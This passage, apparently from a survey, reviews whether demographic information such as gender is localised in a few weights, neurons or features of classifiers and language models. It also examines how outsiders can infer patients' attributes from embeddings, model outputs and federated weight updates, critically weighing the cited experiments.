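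A smaller gap can also be a side effect of damage to the model. If zeroing 10% of the weights lowered everyone's score so far that the model flagged nobody, the false-positive rate would be zero for both sexes and the gap would disappear. PR-AUC might not change, because it depends only on how the scores rank people. Zeroing random weights could have the same effect, but neither Sheng and colleagues nor Wang, Wu and Xing report trying it.

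### Adding a small correction

*Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues, 2022) adds corrections to a few weights instead of zeroing them. The edited model uses θ + δ, where θ is the original weights and δ is the corrections, most of which are zero. Leaving out δ restores the original model. A hospital might want this for a condition such as pregnancy, where sex is relevant to the answer.

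Training chooses δ to minimise the sum of three losses:

L = L_task + L_debias + L_sparsity

The task loss is high when the edited model makes mistakes on its main task. The debiasing loss is high when the representation still reveals the attribute. In the most successful version, this loss comes from adversarial training, described earlier. The sparsity loss counts the corrections that are not zero. A count changes in jumps, so training can't lower it gradually. Hauzenberger and colleagues therefore write each correction as a size multiplied by a mask value and use a smooth approximation of the count. They then keep only the largest corrections, up to 1% of BERT's weights, and train those a little longer.

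They tested the method on biographies, where the task was to predict a person's occupation, and on two sets of tweets. In one set the task was to detect hate speech, and in the other it was to guess whether a tweet mentioned another user. To check the result, they froze each edited model and trained new nonlinear probes on its representations:

| Data and attribute | Chance | Probe accuracy, ordinary model | Probe accuracy, edited model | Task accuracy, ordinary and edited | Weights corrected |
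|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 50% | 67.2% | 53.7% | 84.1%, 84.2% | 0.27% |
| Mention tweets, gender | 50% | 70.4% | 53.0% | 93.5%, 93.5% | 0.01% |
| Mention tweets, age (five groups) | 20% | 53.6% | 30.1% | 93.5%, 93.5% | 1.00% |
| Hate speech tweets, dialect | 50% | 93.0% | 75.4% | 82.0%, 81.2% | 0.18% |

BERT has roughly 110 million weights, so the corrections range from about 11,000 weights to the cap of 1.1 million. These biographies contained no names or pronouns, which is probably why the probe started at 67.2% instead of near 100% as on the similar biographies discussed earlier.

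The figures in the table come from training the main model and the corrections together. The result is weaker for a classifier that is already finished. When Hauzenberger and colleagues trained the corrections afterwards, the probe on the biographies still reached 61.6%.

Hauzenberger and colleagues suggest that the number of corrections reflects how much information about the attribute a model contains, or how much the model must be changed to remove it. Their results on the mention tweets make the first interpretation doubtful. The gender corrections alone lowered the age probe's accuracy from 53.6% to 32.2%. The age corrections, with a hundred times as many weights, lowered it only slightly further, to 30.1%. Hauzenberger and colleagues suggest that gender and age are correlated in this dataset. Even so, the 1% of weights used for age can't be the number needed to hold or remove that information.

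Sheng and colleagues ran the same method on their dementia data and found that their own masks gave a better trade-off between PR-AUC and the false-positive gap. They trained each model on only 480 examples, whereas the original experiments used tens or hundreds of thousands. Sheng and colleagues also measured the model's outputs, while Hauzenberger and colleagues measured encoding and left other notions of fairness to future work.

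### Newer methods that weigh the task against the attribute

Methods that delete weights have trouble with those that respond to both the task and the attribute, such as weights 3 and 4 in the invented example. *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each weight's effect on diagnosis and its effect on a measure of how far the model violates equalized odds. It then fine-tunes the model, making larger changes to weights that matter mostly for the violation and smaller changes to weights that matter for diagnosis. After that, it partly resets the final classifier and retrains it.

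This method consistently reduced differences by sex, skin tone or age on four collections of skin images and two of chest X-rays, with diagnostic accuracy similar to or better than that of other methods. However, the result is weak evidence for localisation because most weights remain free to change. The fine-tuning data are also balanced across groups, and the last-layer experiments on celebrity photographs showed that retraining on balanced data can by itself reduce a model's dependence on an attribute.

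De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, leave every weight at its trained value and learn only which neurons and filters to switch off. (A filter is a group of weights that detects one pattern across an image.) In a network that had learned to use gender when predicting hair colour in CelebA, this raised accuracy from 76.5% to 87.5% on test data in which gender and hair colour were unrelated. This version needed no gender labels, because it used the predictions of a briefly trained network in their place. But it removed 67% of the weights, which is not a small set.

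This team did compare its choice of filters with random ones, using handwritten digits whose background colour was the shortcut. Deleting random filters quickly lowered accuracy, and deleting those with the smallest weights lowered it more slowly. Only the learned choice did better than the original network, so it mattered which filters the team deleted.

The experiment still doesn't establish that the network stored colour in the deleted filters. The training objective gave extra weight to digits with unusual colours and also penalised information about colour. Accuracy was 96.1% with the penalty and 96.0% without it, so the search had mostly found filters whose removal helped with unusual examples.

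### A sufficient edit does not show exclusive storage

Suppressing the attribute by editing a small set of weights is useful in practice, but it does not imply that the information is stored only in those weights.

The earlier example of a hundred activations shows why. Suppose each activation equals the group label, 0 or 1. Changing one activation's weight from 0.0139 to −1.3761 brings the total to zero, so editing 1% of the weights is sufficient. But the other 99 weights, which are unchanged, produced 99% of the original effect. The same change to any of them would have worked equally well, so different people could find different one-weight edits.

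Hauzenberger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT five times with different random starting points and compared which weights received corrections. The sets were largely separate. If gender were stored in one small set of weights, the five runs should have corrected mostly the same ones. The evidence against a single set would be stronger if all five runs had edited the same finished classifier, since random differences in training could also affect where a model stores information.

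It is hard to check whether a localisation method has found the correct location in a real model, because nobody knows where that is. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using a second localisation method as the answer key only measures whether the two methods agree, so they chose the location themselves. They trained language models on personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers, and let the data about each group of people change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

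Boglioni and colleagues then applied leading methods for making a model forget. The methods worked well judging by the models' answers, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers restricted a simple forgetting method to the correct weights, it erased the details much more robustly. A phone number stored in known weights is a simpler target than gender, which a model may pick up from thousands of features of a text. But the experiment shows directly that a method can keep information out of a model's answers without finding the weights that hold it.

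### Which controls would support a stronger claim

The most obvious control for the dementia experiments is to zero random weights. The random masks should remove the same number of weights from each matrix as the gender mask, and of similar size, because deleting large weights or weights in a sensitive layer does more damage. If many such masks left the false-positive gap near 0.22 and PR-AUC near 0.80, that would be good evidence that the weights on the gender list matter more than others. The ranking would have added nothing if random masks also lowered the gap to about 0.03.

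Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, made this kind of comparison on a different problem, making an image classifier forget one class of object. They trained the classifier to give random wrong labels to pictures of that class, and varied only which weights could change: those with the largest gradients for the class, a random set of the same size, or all of them.

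The choice made no meaningful difference to how much information about the class remained in the representation. With ten object classes, simple tests recovered the supposedly forgotten class about 52 percentage points better than they did from a network that had never seen it. One reason is that, before any mask was applied, about 92% of the gradient's squared size was already in the last layers, so the masks all led to changes in much the same part of the network. But when Habbati and colleagues froze those layers and trained only the earlier ones, the classifier could still learn to stop naming the class.

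They also found that the masks for different classes selected many of the same weights. This matters for the Dual Filter because Sheng and colleagues take the overlap between the dementia and gender lists as a sign that the model handles the two in an entangled way. But some overlap would occur by chance. In the invented example, two random lists of four weights out of ten would share 1.6 on average. Some weights may also change a lot during fine-tuning whatever the labels are. Training a third copy of BERT on shuffled gender labels would identify those weights, and a mask made from them should do much less to close the gap than the real gender mask.

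Passing these tests would support localisation, in the sense that gender affects the output more through the selected weights than through others. To show that gender is stored only in those weights, researchers would also need to train a new probe after the edit and find that it cannot recover gender from any layer where this was possible before. They would also need to repeat the search in the same model, excluding the first set of weights. If a second set of similar size suppresses gender equally well, the first set was not the only place to intervene. The five largely separate sets in BERT suggest this is likely.

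## Demographic neurons and circuits in language models

A classifier that detects dementia has one output, so researchers can look for the weights through which gender affects it. A language model such as GPT-2 or Llama predicts the next word of any text, and gender rightly affects many of those predictions. For example, "she" is correct after "My sister said that", but a preference for "she" after "The nurse said that" is a stereotype. Researchers have tried to find the parts of a model that produce the stereotype, and more recently have checked whether those parts also produce the correct uses of gender. These studies concern the attributes of people in the text, not those of the user.

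Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each word into a vector and passes it through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones, and feed-forward neurons transform each word's vector separately. Each layer adds its results to the vector instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can reach the end directly. This running total is called the residual stream. GPT-2 Small, an early model that researchers still often use, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

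### Tracing a pronoun

Suppose a model given the prompt "The nurse said that" assigns a probability of 22% to "she" and 3% to "he". Several methods can find which components are responsible for the difference.

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution. A researcher sets a neuron's activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, and runs the model on the same sentence again. If the probability of "she" falls from 22% to 15%, the neuron was contributing to that prediction.

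**Activation patching** replaces a neuron's activation with its value from another sentence. The researcher runs "The man said that", records the neuron's activation at "man", and inserts it at "nurse" while the model processes the original sentence. If "he" becomes more likely, the neuron carries some of the information that distinguishes the two words.

Testing every component separately is slow in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. **Integrated gradients** raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps and measures how steeply the probability of "she" changes at each step. The neuron's score is the average slope multiplied by the actual activation. With an activation of 2 and an average slope of 0.03, the score is 0.06, so the neuron accounts for about 6 percentage points of the probability.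 Averaging helps because a single gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change in activation. **Attribution patching** similarly estimates the effect of patching by multiplying a slope by the difference between the activations for "man" and "nurse".

A **circuit** is a set of connections that can reproduce a behaviour without the rest of the network. For the nurse sentence, it might include an attention head that copies information from "nurse" to "that" and later neurons that turn this into "she". To find a circuit, researchers score every connection, keep the highest-scoring ones, and replace the activations passing through the rest with those from a contrasting sentence. The circuit is "faithful" to the extent that the model still behaves as before.

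Because single neurons can mix several concepts, some researchers use a **sparse autoencoder**, a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. The active features for "nurse" might correspond to hospitals, jobs and women. Researchers can set the feature for women to zero, convert the result back into activations and see whether the model still prefers "she".

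### The origin of the "few components" claim

The claim that few components carry gender bias goes back to 2020, when Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied mediation analysis, a method from medical statistics, to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects their recovery. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on recovery from its indirect effect through the aspirin. In a language model, changing a word in the input corresponds to taking the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

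Their measure of bias, y, is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. For "The nurse said that", y is 3.1%/22.4%, or about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises it to 13.1. The proportional change is the total effect:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

The indirect effect uses the same formula, but the sentence still contains "nurse" and activation patching sets only the chosen component to the value it would have for "man". For the direct effect, the sentence contains "man" and the component keeps its value for "nurse".

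Vig and colleagues applied this to 2,873 sentences, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 Small, patching 4% of the neurons had as much effect as patching all of them. Most of the 4% were in the word embeddings and the first layer. The researchers also tested attention heads on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" suggests the model takes "she" to be the nurse. Ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as all 144, and the first six that the search selected were in two neighbouring layers. A network with random weights did not show this concentration.

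Although ten heads match the full effect, the other 134 may also influence it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a longer version of the paper, reports that many heads reduce the effect. Suppose some heads contribute +10 in total and others −4, for a net effect of 6. A few of the positive heads could reach 6 on their own, leaving out other positive heads worth +4.

The concentration in the earliest layers is also partly expected, because the patches changed neurons only at the profession word, and replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word. It is more informative that a small share of the entries was enough. The results also depend on the comparison. When the team replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effects were spread across the layers, and only about 30 of the 100 most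 influential neurons were in the embeddings or the first layer.

A larger problem is that the total effect combines stereotypes with correct knowledge. A model that assigns "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" has no stereotype about nurses, but if "he" is 13.1 times as likely as "she" after "man", its total effect is still 13.1/1 − 1, or 12.1. Components with a large indirect effect may therefore be the ones that encode the link between "man" and "he", and removing those would be a mistake.

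### Stereotypes and correct gender use the same neurons

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) separated factual gender from stereotyped gender. They used prompts such as "The sister is nice, isn't" for factual gender and "The nurse is nice, isn't" for stereotyped gender. In other prompts, they asked for a gender directly. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, which have about eight and seven billion weights.

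For each type of prompt, the study looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance, then tested it on the other types. In Llama, the circuit for naming a gender from a stereotype fully recovered the model's performance at naming a gender from a pronoun. Circuits for factual prompts also worked well on stereotyped ones. Some of this overlap is probably unrelated to gender, since the prompts share templates and any circuit must include the components needed to answer that kind of question. Testing a circuit for similar questions on another subject would show how much of the overlap is unrelated to gender.

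The ablation results are more direct evidence. Veloso and Schütze used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers, then set the top 10 or 50 to zero. Llama has more than 450,000 such neurons. They measured how the model divided its probability between the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person"):

| Prompts and model | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
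|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped, original Llama | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotyped, 50 neurons zeroed | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual, original Llama | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual, 50 neurons zeroed | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Zeroing 50 random neurons changed these figures by at most 0.02 points, so the choice of neurons mattered. But the stereotype weakened mainly because the model moved towards neutral words. When only the two gendered answers are counted, the ablation reduced the expected gender's share more on factual prompts, where the expected gender is correct (from 93% to 87%), than on stereotyped ones (from 70% to 66%).

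The size of the effect also depends on how the ablation is done. Veloso and Schütze caution that setting neurons to either zero or their average values can put a model in a state that never occurred in training. In Llama, the expected answer to stereotyped prompts fell by 21 points with zeros but only 6 with averages. In Olmo, averages lowered it by 14 points on stereotyped prompts and 33 on factual ones.

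In Llama, zeroing 50 neurons that contribute to stereotyped answers but not to factual ones changed none of the model's preferred answers. Most of the neurons that mattered for stereotyped answers also mattered for factual ones.

Ablation can also damage grammar. For stereotyped prompts that call for a pronoun, Veloso and Schütze collected Olmo's ten most likely next words before and after zeroing five neurons. Personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. This would look like an improvement on a test that measured only whether "she" had become less likely after "nurse".

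### Can a model lose the bias and still recognise the group?

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by ablating sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to assign a gender or race to names, where an association is legitimate, and to 41 professions, where it is a stereotype. They measured accuracy against a list of 400 names and used KL divergence for the professions, which is zero when the model assigns every group equally often and grows as its answers become more uneven.

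They selected up to 100 features per layer by one of two rules. Attribution picks features that contribute most to the probability of the answer, as estimated by integrated gradients. Correlation picks those whose activity most closely tracks a demographic label. The main results were:

| Features ablated | Change in name accuracy | Change in profession bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of names, by attribution | +0.8% | −6.1% |
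| Race of names, by attribution | −2.1% | −34.2% |
| Race of professions, by correlation | −14.5% | little improvement |

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and recognition have independent mechanisms. The race result in the second row is fair evidence that an edit can reduce a stereotype by much more than it harms recognition. Although bias fell for engineers, developers and sheriffs, it rose for janitors and carpenters. Ablating only the race features that both rules selected could raise bias by more than 95%.

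The gender result doesn't show that the model's ability to recognise gender is separate from the stereotype, because the experiment did not remove that ability. The ablated features were the ones that attribution had ranked as most important for recognising the gender of names, but the model still did this as well as before. Either it had other ways to do so, or the ranking had missed the features it relied on. The effect on bias was also small. Bias fell by only 6.1%, and for most professions it did not change at all.

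In a third task, the model had to say how much education each profession requires, with US labour statistics as the reference. Correlation-based ablation reduced the bias by about 31%, but attribution-based ablation increased it by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost every job. The model may have used the ablated features to tell professions apart and defaulted to a common answer without them.

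### When removing neurons hardly matters

Some searches have found neurons that look closely tied to stereotypes but have almost no effect on the model's output. In the thesis *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) studied GPT-2 Small and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 using StereoSet, a benchmark that provides a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless version of each sentence.

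In GPT-2, D'Souza looked for neurons that were much more active for the stereotyped version of a text. Some had activation ratios above 700,000. Ablating the top 100 neurons of each of three kinds, one at a time, changed the likelihood of stereotyped text by an average of 0.03% at most. The thesis gives inconsistent figures for the largest single effect, but the highest is 2.38%. Between 41% and 51% of the ablations made the stereotype more likely. The large ratios are probably a poor guide to a neuron's effect, since a ratio can be huge just because its denominator is close to zero.

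D'Souza also trained nonlinear probes on attention-head activity to identify which of two sentences was the stereotyped one. Their accuracy was 73% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama, and removing the most influential 5% of the probes' inputs reduced both to chance. But zeroing about 400 influential neurons in the language models themselves barely changed how often the models preferred the stereotyped sentence. The rate fell from 56.0% to 55.9% in GPT-2 and from 58.2% to 57.7% in Llama, where 50% would mean no preference.

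D'Souza's explanation is redundancy. Suppose two heads can each pass on the association between "nurse" and women, and either one is enough. Ablating one head changes nothing, so testing components one at a time would miss both, even though ablating the pair would make a large difference. The residual stream makes this duplication easy, because later layers can still read what earlier ones wrote. In GPT-2, a probe on the word embeddings alone was already right 73% of the time.

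A simpler explanation is that the probe's top-ranked neurons were never important to the model's choice of words. A probe that does as well on embeddings as on the attention heads may be recognising words that tend to appear in stereotypes. The thesis doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Ablating progressively larger sets of neurons, chosen for their effect on the output, would be a better test of redundancy.

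### Neurons that push in both directions

*Fairness Pruning*, discussed earlier for its mixed effects on bias, also argues for redundancy. Martra and colleagues ran pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "A man approached the officer on the street" and the same sentence with "woman". They scored each neuron by the size of the difference in its average activation between the two prompts. Like the Confounding Filter's ranking, this score ignores the direction of the effect.

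They zeroed between 1 and 40 neurons in two Llama 3.2 models and in Salamandra-2B, which has strong training in Spanish. To measure bias they used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions in which the text either leaves the answer open or makes it clear. Positive scores mean that the model leans towards the stereotype. These are the scores for religion:

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias when the answer is open | Bias when the answer is clear |
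|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| | 5 | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| | 40 | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0 | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| | 5 | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| | 20 | 1.5% | −1.7% |

Zeroing more neurons did not steadily reduce the bias, and zeroing 20 in the larger model reversed the bias's direction on clear questions. In the 1B model, zeroing only the highest-scoring neuron changed overall bias scores by about 0.1 points. Martra and colleagues conclude that the neurons are regulators within a redundant system, not places where the model stores stereotypes.

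A mixture of neurons with opposite effects would explain the reversals, but the team never measured the direction of each neuron's effect. The experiments also did not include random neurons for comparison, so some of the smaller changes could be noise. A neuron might also strengthen a stereotype in one sentence and weaken it in another. Zeroing the same five race-related neurons made a police officer's words less violent in one generated story and introduced hostility towards a Latino family in another.

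The results depend on how the neurons are selected. Martra and colleagues contrast their results with a study of BERT by Voria and co-authors, which selected neurons that contributed to a particular stereotyped answer. Zeroing one to three of them per stereotype consistently made the model less confident in that answer.

Their gender experiments used only Salamandra. In one Spanish example, a girl says she wants to be a pilot. In the original model's continuation, the adults felt sorry for her. After the team zeroed five neurons, the adults in the continuation thought it was a great idea but couldn't imagine her flying. This single text was chosen as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often the edit helps.

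The 1B model kept an average of 99.49% of its performance on general benchmarks. Martra and colleagues infer that demographic processing and general abilities use separable circuits. But these benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and language modelling as a whole, so a model could do well on them while getting worse at matching "sister" with "she".

### Features across languages

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) compares probes, attribution and ablation in the same three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It uses questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish about six characteristics, including gender identity and age.

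A linear probe for distinguishing stereotyped answers from correct ones worked best in the middle layers, but the final layer had the greatest influence on the output as measured by attribution patching. The two peaks were 36% to 53% of the network's depth apart. The late peak is partly a result of the method, because the model's output is computed from the final layer, so whatever decides the answer has to be present there. Still, someone choosing a layer to edit would have picked a different one using probe scores than using attribution.

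The team then selected sparse-autoencoder features that were more active for stereotyped answers and ablated them one at a time. They repeated this with four collections of autoencoders, two of them for the same Llama model:

| Autoencoders | Features ablated | Ablations that reduced bias | Statistically significant reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on English | 535 | 62.5% | 9.6% |
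| Gemma, trained on English | 744 | 58.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen, multilingual | 702 | 50.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama, multilingual | 499 | 43.4% | 1.8% |

At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce significant reductions in about 2.5% of tests. Only the English Llama autoencoders produced them far more often than that. The multilingual ones decompose the same network but did no better than chance, so the result depends heavily on how researchers divide the activations into features. The two sets of autoencoders also differ in sparsity and configuration, so the language of the training text may not explain the difference in results.

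The features often had recognisable meanings. Of the 139 English Llama features with existing descriptions, 123 had one that matched the characteristic for which the team had selected them. The gender features included groups for pronouns, words such as "women", and family roles. But a sensible description did not predict the effect of ablation. Removing disability-related features shifted bias towards the stereotype with the English Llama autoencoders and away from it with the Gemma ones.

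Between 6% and 18% of the features had similar effects across languages, and none had similar effects across all types of stereotype. Martra and colleagues found a comparable lack of transfer for neurons in their Llama models, where only 13% to 20% of the neurons listed for a characteristic in English or Spanish were listed in both languages.

### Localised or distributed?

The case for localisation rests mainly on comparisons with random components. Intervening on fifty selected neurons in Llama moved 21 points of probability away from stereotyped answers, while intervening on fifty random ones had no measurable effect. The GPT-2 results, involving ten heads and 4% of neurons, also support localisation. The evidence against it is that single neurons have tiny effects, the word embeddings already contain stereotype-related information, and results vary with the language and the choice of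 dictionary.

Both can be true. A few components may have an unusually large effect on a particular pronoun even though many others carry information about gender. Many of the apparent contradictions also come from differences in what researchers selected and measured:

| Study | How the team chose components | What it changed | Check for side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Effect of patching on the output | 4% of neurons, or 10 heads | None, since patching was a diagnostic test |
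| Veloso and Schütze | Integrated gradients | 10 or 50 neurons | Factual gender |
| Shan and Mueller | Attribution or correlation | Up to 100 features per layer | Recognition of names |
| D'Souza | Activation ratios or influence on a probe | One neuron, or about 400 | Preference for meaningful sentences |
| Martra and colleagues | Size of activation differences | 1 to 40 neurons | General benchmarks |
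| Tumurchuluun and colleagues | Activation differences between answers | One feature | Other languages and stereotypes |

The early layers stood out in GPT-2, while Martra and colleagues found the strongest signal in the final layer of every model they tested. These findings are compatible because the methods differ. The GPT-2 result comes from changing the model's representation of a single word, while Martra and colleagues compared the size of activations, which may simply be larger near the final layer.

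The contrast between 50 influential neurons and 400 unimportant ones is also weaker than it seems, partly because D'Souza chose neurons that helped a probe, while Veloso and Schütze chose neurons that affected the answer. The effect of zeroing the 50 Llama neurons depends on the benchmark. On 104 gender examples from StereoSet, the benchmark used in the thesis, zeroing them lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer by a statistically insignificant 2.7 points.

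The main disagreement is over whether an edit can remove gender stereotypes without affecting correct gender. Veloso and Schütze say ablation is unreliable for this because the two are entangled, while Shan and Mueller say the mechanisms are independent. The studies used different models, components and tests, so both sets of measurements can be accurate, but the general conclusions can't both be true. For gender, the evidence for entanglement is stronger, because Veloso and Schütze's ablation clearly affected stereotypes and also harmed factual answers. Ablating the Gemma features and testing the model on prompts about sisters and nurses would be a more direct comparison.

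## What outsiders can infer from embeddings, weights and outputs

The experiments on neurons and circuits required full access to the model. A partner clinic, a software vendor or someone with a login to the hospital's prediction service sees much less, perhaps only a file of embeddings or a score. They might still try to infer four things:

| Inference | What the outsider sees | What the outsider learns |
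|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference from an embedding | A patient's Z | That patient's group |
| Attribute inference from outputs | The model's scores or decisions, plus other facts about a patient | That patient's group |
| Property inference | The model, or its answers to queries | The share of training patients who belong to group 1 |
| Membership inference | The model's answers, plus a patient's record | Whether that patient was in the training data |

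In each case, what counts is how much better the outsider does with this access than without it.

### Embeddings that leave the hospital

Organisations store embeddings for search, monitoring and quality checks, sometimes under looser access rules than the original records. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues tested what a recipient could learn from them. They used Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital stays from clinical notes and saved two vectors per note, the model's activations at the end of the prompt and the average of its activations over the whole prompt. They trained probes to predict the race recorded in the patient's file, using equal numbers from five groups, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

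A linear probe was right 23% of the time on the end-of-prompt vector and about 32% of the time on the average vector. Adversarial training aimed at the end-of-prompt vector lowered the probe's accuracy on it to 20.3% with little loss in summary quality, but accuracy on the average vector stayed at about 32%. When the training targeted the average vector instead, the best version still left accuracy on it at 30.8%. A hospital that tests one vector and shares the other could therefore badly misjudge how much outsiders can infer from the one it shares.

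An accuracy of 32% is far from reliable identification, but because the groups were equal in size, it shows that the vectors gave some information about race beyond the group sizes. The summaries did too, since a classifier identified race from them 29.9% of the time. Accuracy was about the same for summaries written by clinicians (29.8%), which suggests that the clinical content itself carries the information.

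Embeddings reveal much more in some login systems. Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, studied 11 models that recognise people by how they speak, type, walk or move their eyes. Someone with access to such a model and recordings of people of known gender can train a probe, then apply it to strangers' embeddings. Across nine datasets, the probes' accuracy for gender was:

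| Signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Voice | 86% to 95% |
| Eye movements | 57% to 78% |
| Typing and touch | 61% to 69% |
| Walking | 50% to 70% |

Khan and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, but men outnumber women in most of the datasets. In one typing dataset, always guessing "man" would be correct about 61% of the time, not far below the probes' 67% to 69%. The team also reports only the best of four probes for each model, which favours high scores. The voice result is clear despite this, but the typing results are weaker evidence.

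How strongly a model encoded gender was a poor predictor of how easily the team could remove it. An adversarial method lowered the accuracy of predicting gender from the two voice models to 52% and 57%. It only slightly raised their equal error rate, at which a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often, from 0.9% to 1.0% in one model and from 4.6% to 4.8% in the other. With typing, one method raised the error rate from 12% to 45% and improved privacy only modestly.

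Khan and colleagues conclude that gender is easy to remove when gender and identity lie along separate directions in the embedding, but they infer this from the removal results and don't measure it directly. They also describe typing embeddings as resistant to all four methods they tried, although in one of their results gender accuracy fell from 62% to 50% while the error rate rose only from 15.4% to 16.2%.

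### Working backwards from outputs

Suppose an outsider knows a patient's scan and diagnosis but not their group, and can query the version of the hospital model that takes the group as an input, with a weight of 1.39. The outsider submits the scan once with each group and picks the group for which the model is more confident in the correct diagnosis. For a sick patient with the finding, the model's score is 89% with group 1 and 67% with the other group, so the outsider guesses group 1.

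This rule assigns every sick patient to group 1 and every healthy patient to group 0. It is right for 500 of the 700 sick patients and 800 of the 1,300 healthy ones, or 65% overall, compared with 50% for random guessing. But anyone who knew that the disease was more common in group 1 would make the same guesses without the model.

*DeSIA* (2025) cites evidence that popular attacks on a model's outputs often do no better than filling in the attribute from known correlations, which it calls the imputation issue. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) gives an example from the 2010 US census. An analysis concluded that the published data were highly vulnerable, but assigning people the majority race or ethnicity was an equally good attack.

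Another baseline is to run the same attack on people who were not in the training data. In the hospital example, the attack would work equally well on new patients from the same population, so the model would have exposed a pattern in that population rather than something particular to the patients in its training data.

In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) object that the imputation baseline is often unrealistically strong, because few outsiders have data that closely match a private training set. They also argue that average accuracy hides which people are most at risk. In their attack, they first look for groups in which switching the sensitive attribute changes the model's confidence most, a sign that the attribute and the label are strongly correlated there. They then guess the attribute only for people in those groups.

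They tested this on the Adult census records:

| Method | Accuracy on everyone | Accuracy on the tenth it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| Imputation from closely matching data | 74.5% | 77.9% |
| Imputation from poorly matching data | 65.1% | 68.7% |

Targeting made a large difference, and querying the model beat even the stronger baseline. But that advantage came from combining several characteristics to choose the targets. When Kabir and colleagues chose targets by occupation alone, querying the model and imputing from matching data were both about 82% accurate.

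On a set of Texas hospital records, the attack was 100% accurate in the most vulnerable 1%. That result is weaker evidence of real risks, because the team had sampled the records so that the correlation between sex and the label varied widely between groups. On census data sampled the same way, the attack's accuracy in the most vulnerable group fell from 73.8% to 62.9% when the team made the correlation equal in every group before training.

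### What a weight update gives away

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of a shared model on their own device and sends back only the updated weights. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) tested what the server could infer about a speaker from those weights. Without access to the speaker's audio, their attacker fine-tunes the shared model separately on public recordings of people with known attributes. It summarises each set of weights with simple statistics, such as the mean and range of each weight matrix, and averages these across each group of people who share an attribute. It then computes the same statistics for the unknown speaker's weights and assigns the speaker to the group with the closest average.

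In three speech-recognition models, this distinguished native from non-native English speakers with 80% to 100% accuracy, and speakers aged 18 to 24 from those aged 35 to 44 with 94% to 100% accuracy. For gender, accuracy was 46% to 64%. The gender test used 50 speakers, so even the highest result is only about two standard deviations above guessing.

The weak result for gender is surprising because gender is easy to recognise in a voice, and the voice embeddings in Khan and colleagues' study revealed it almost perfectly. Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that updates mainly reveal what a model has not yet learned. Two of the three models had been trained on audiobooks read by native speakers of both sexes, so they needed little adjustment for a woman's voice and more for an unfamiliar accent.

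To test this, they fine-tuned one model on 137 recordings covering ten accents. The attack could tell each of these accents apart with at least 90% accuracy before the fine-tuning, but with at most 20% afterwards. It still worked well on five accents that the fine-tuning had left out. These results support their explanation and suggest that the fine-tuning had not made every update uninformative.

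The conditions favoured the attacker, though. Each update came from a single recording, and in the accent, age and gender tests every speaker read the same sentence. The age test involved only 70 men. Real updates combine more varied speech, which could make the attributes harder to separate.

### Facts about the whole training set

Property inference exposes the organisation that supplied the data more than any individual. *Dataset-Level Attribute Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) gives the example of two hospitals that pool their records to train a model that predicts how long patients will stay. One hospital then uses the model to find out whether the other has more female than male patients.

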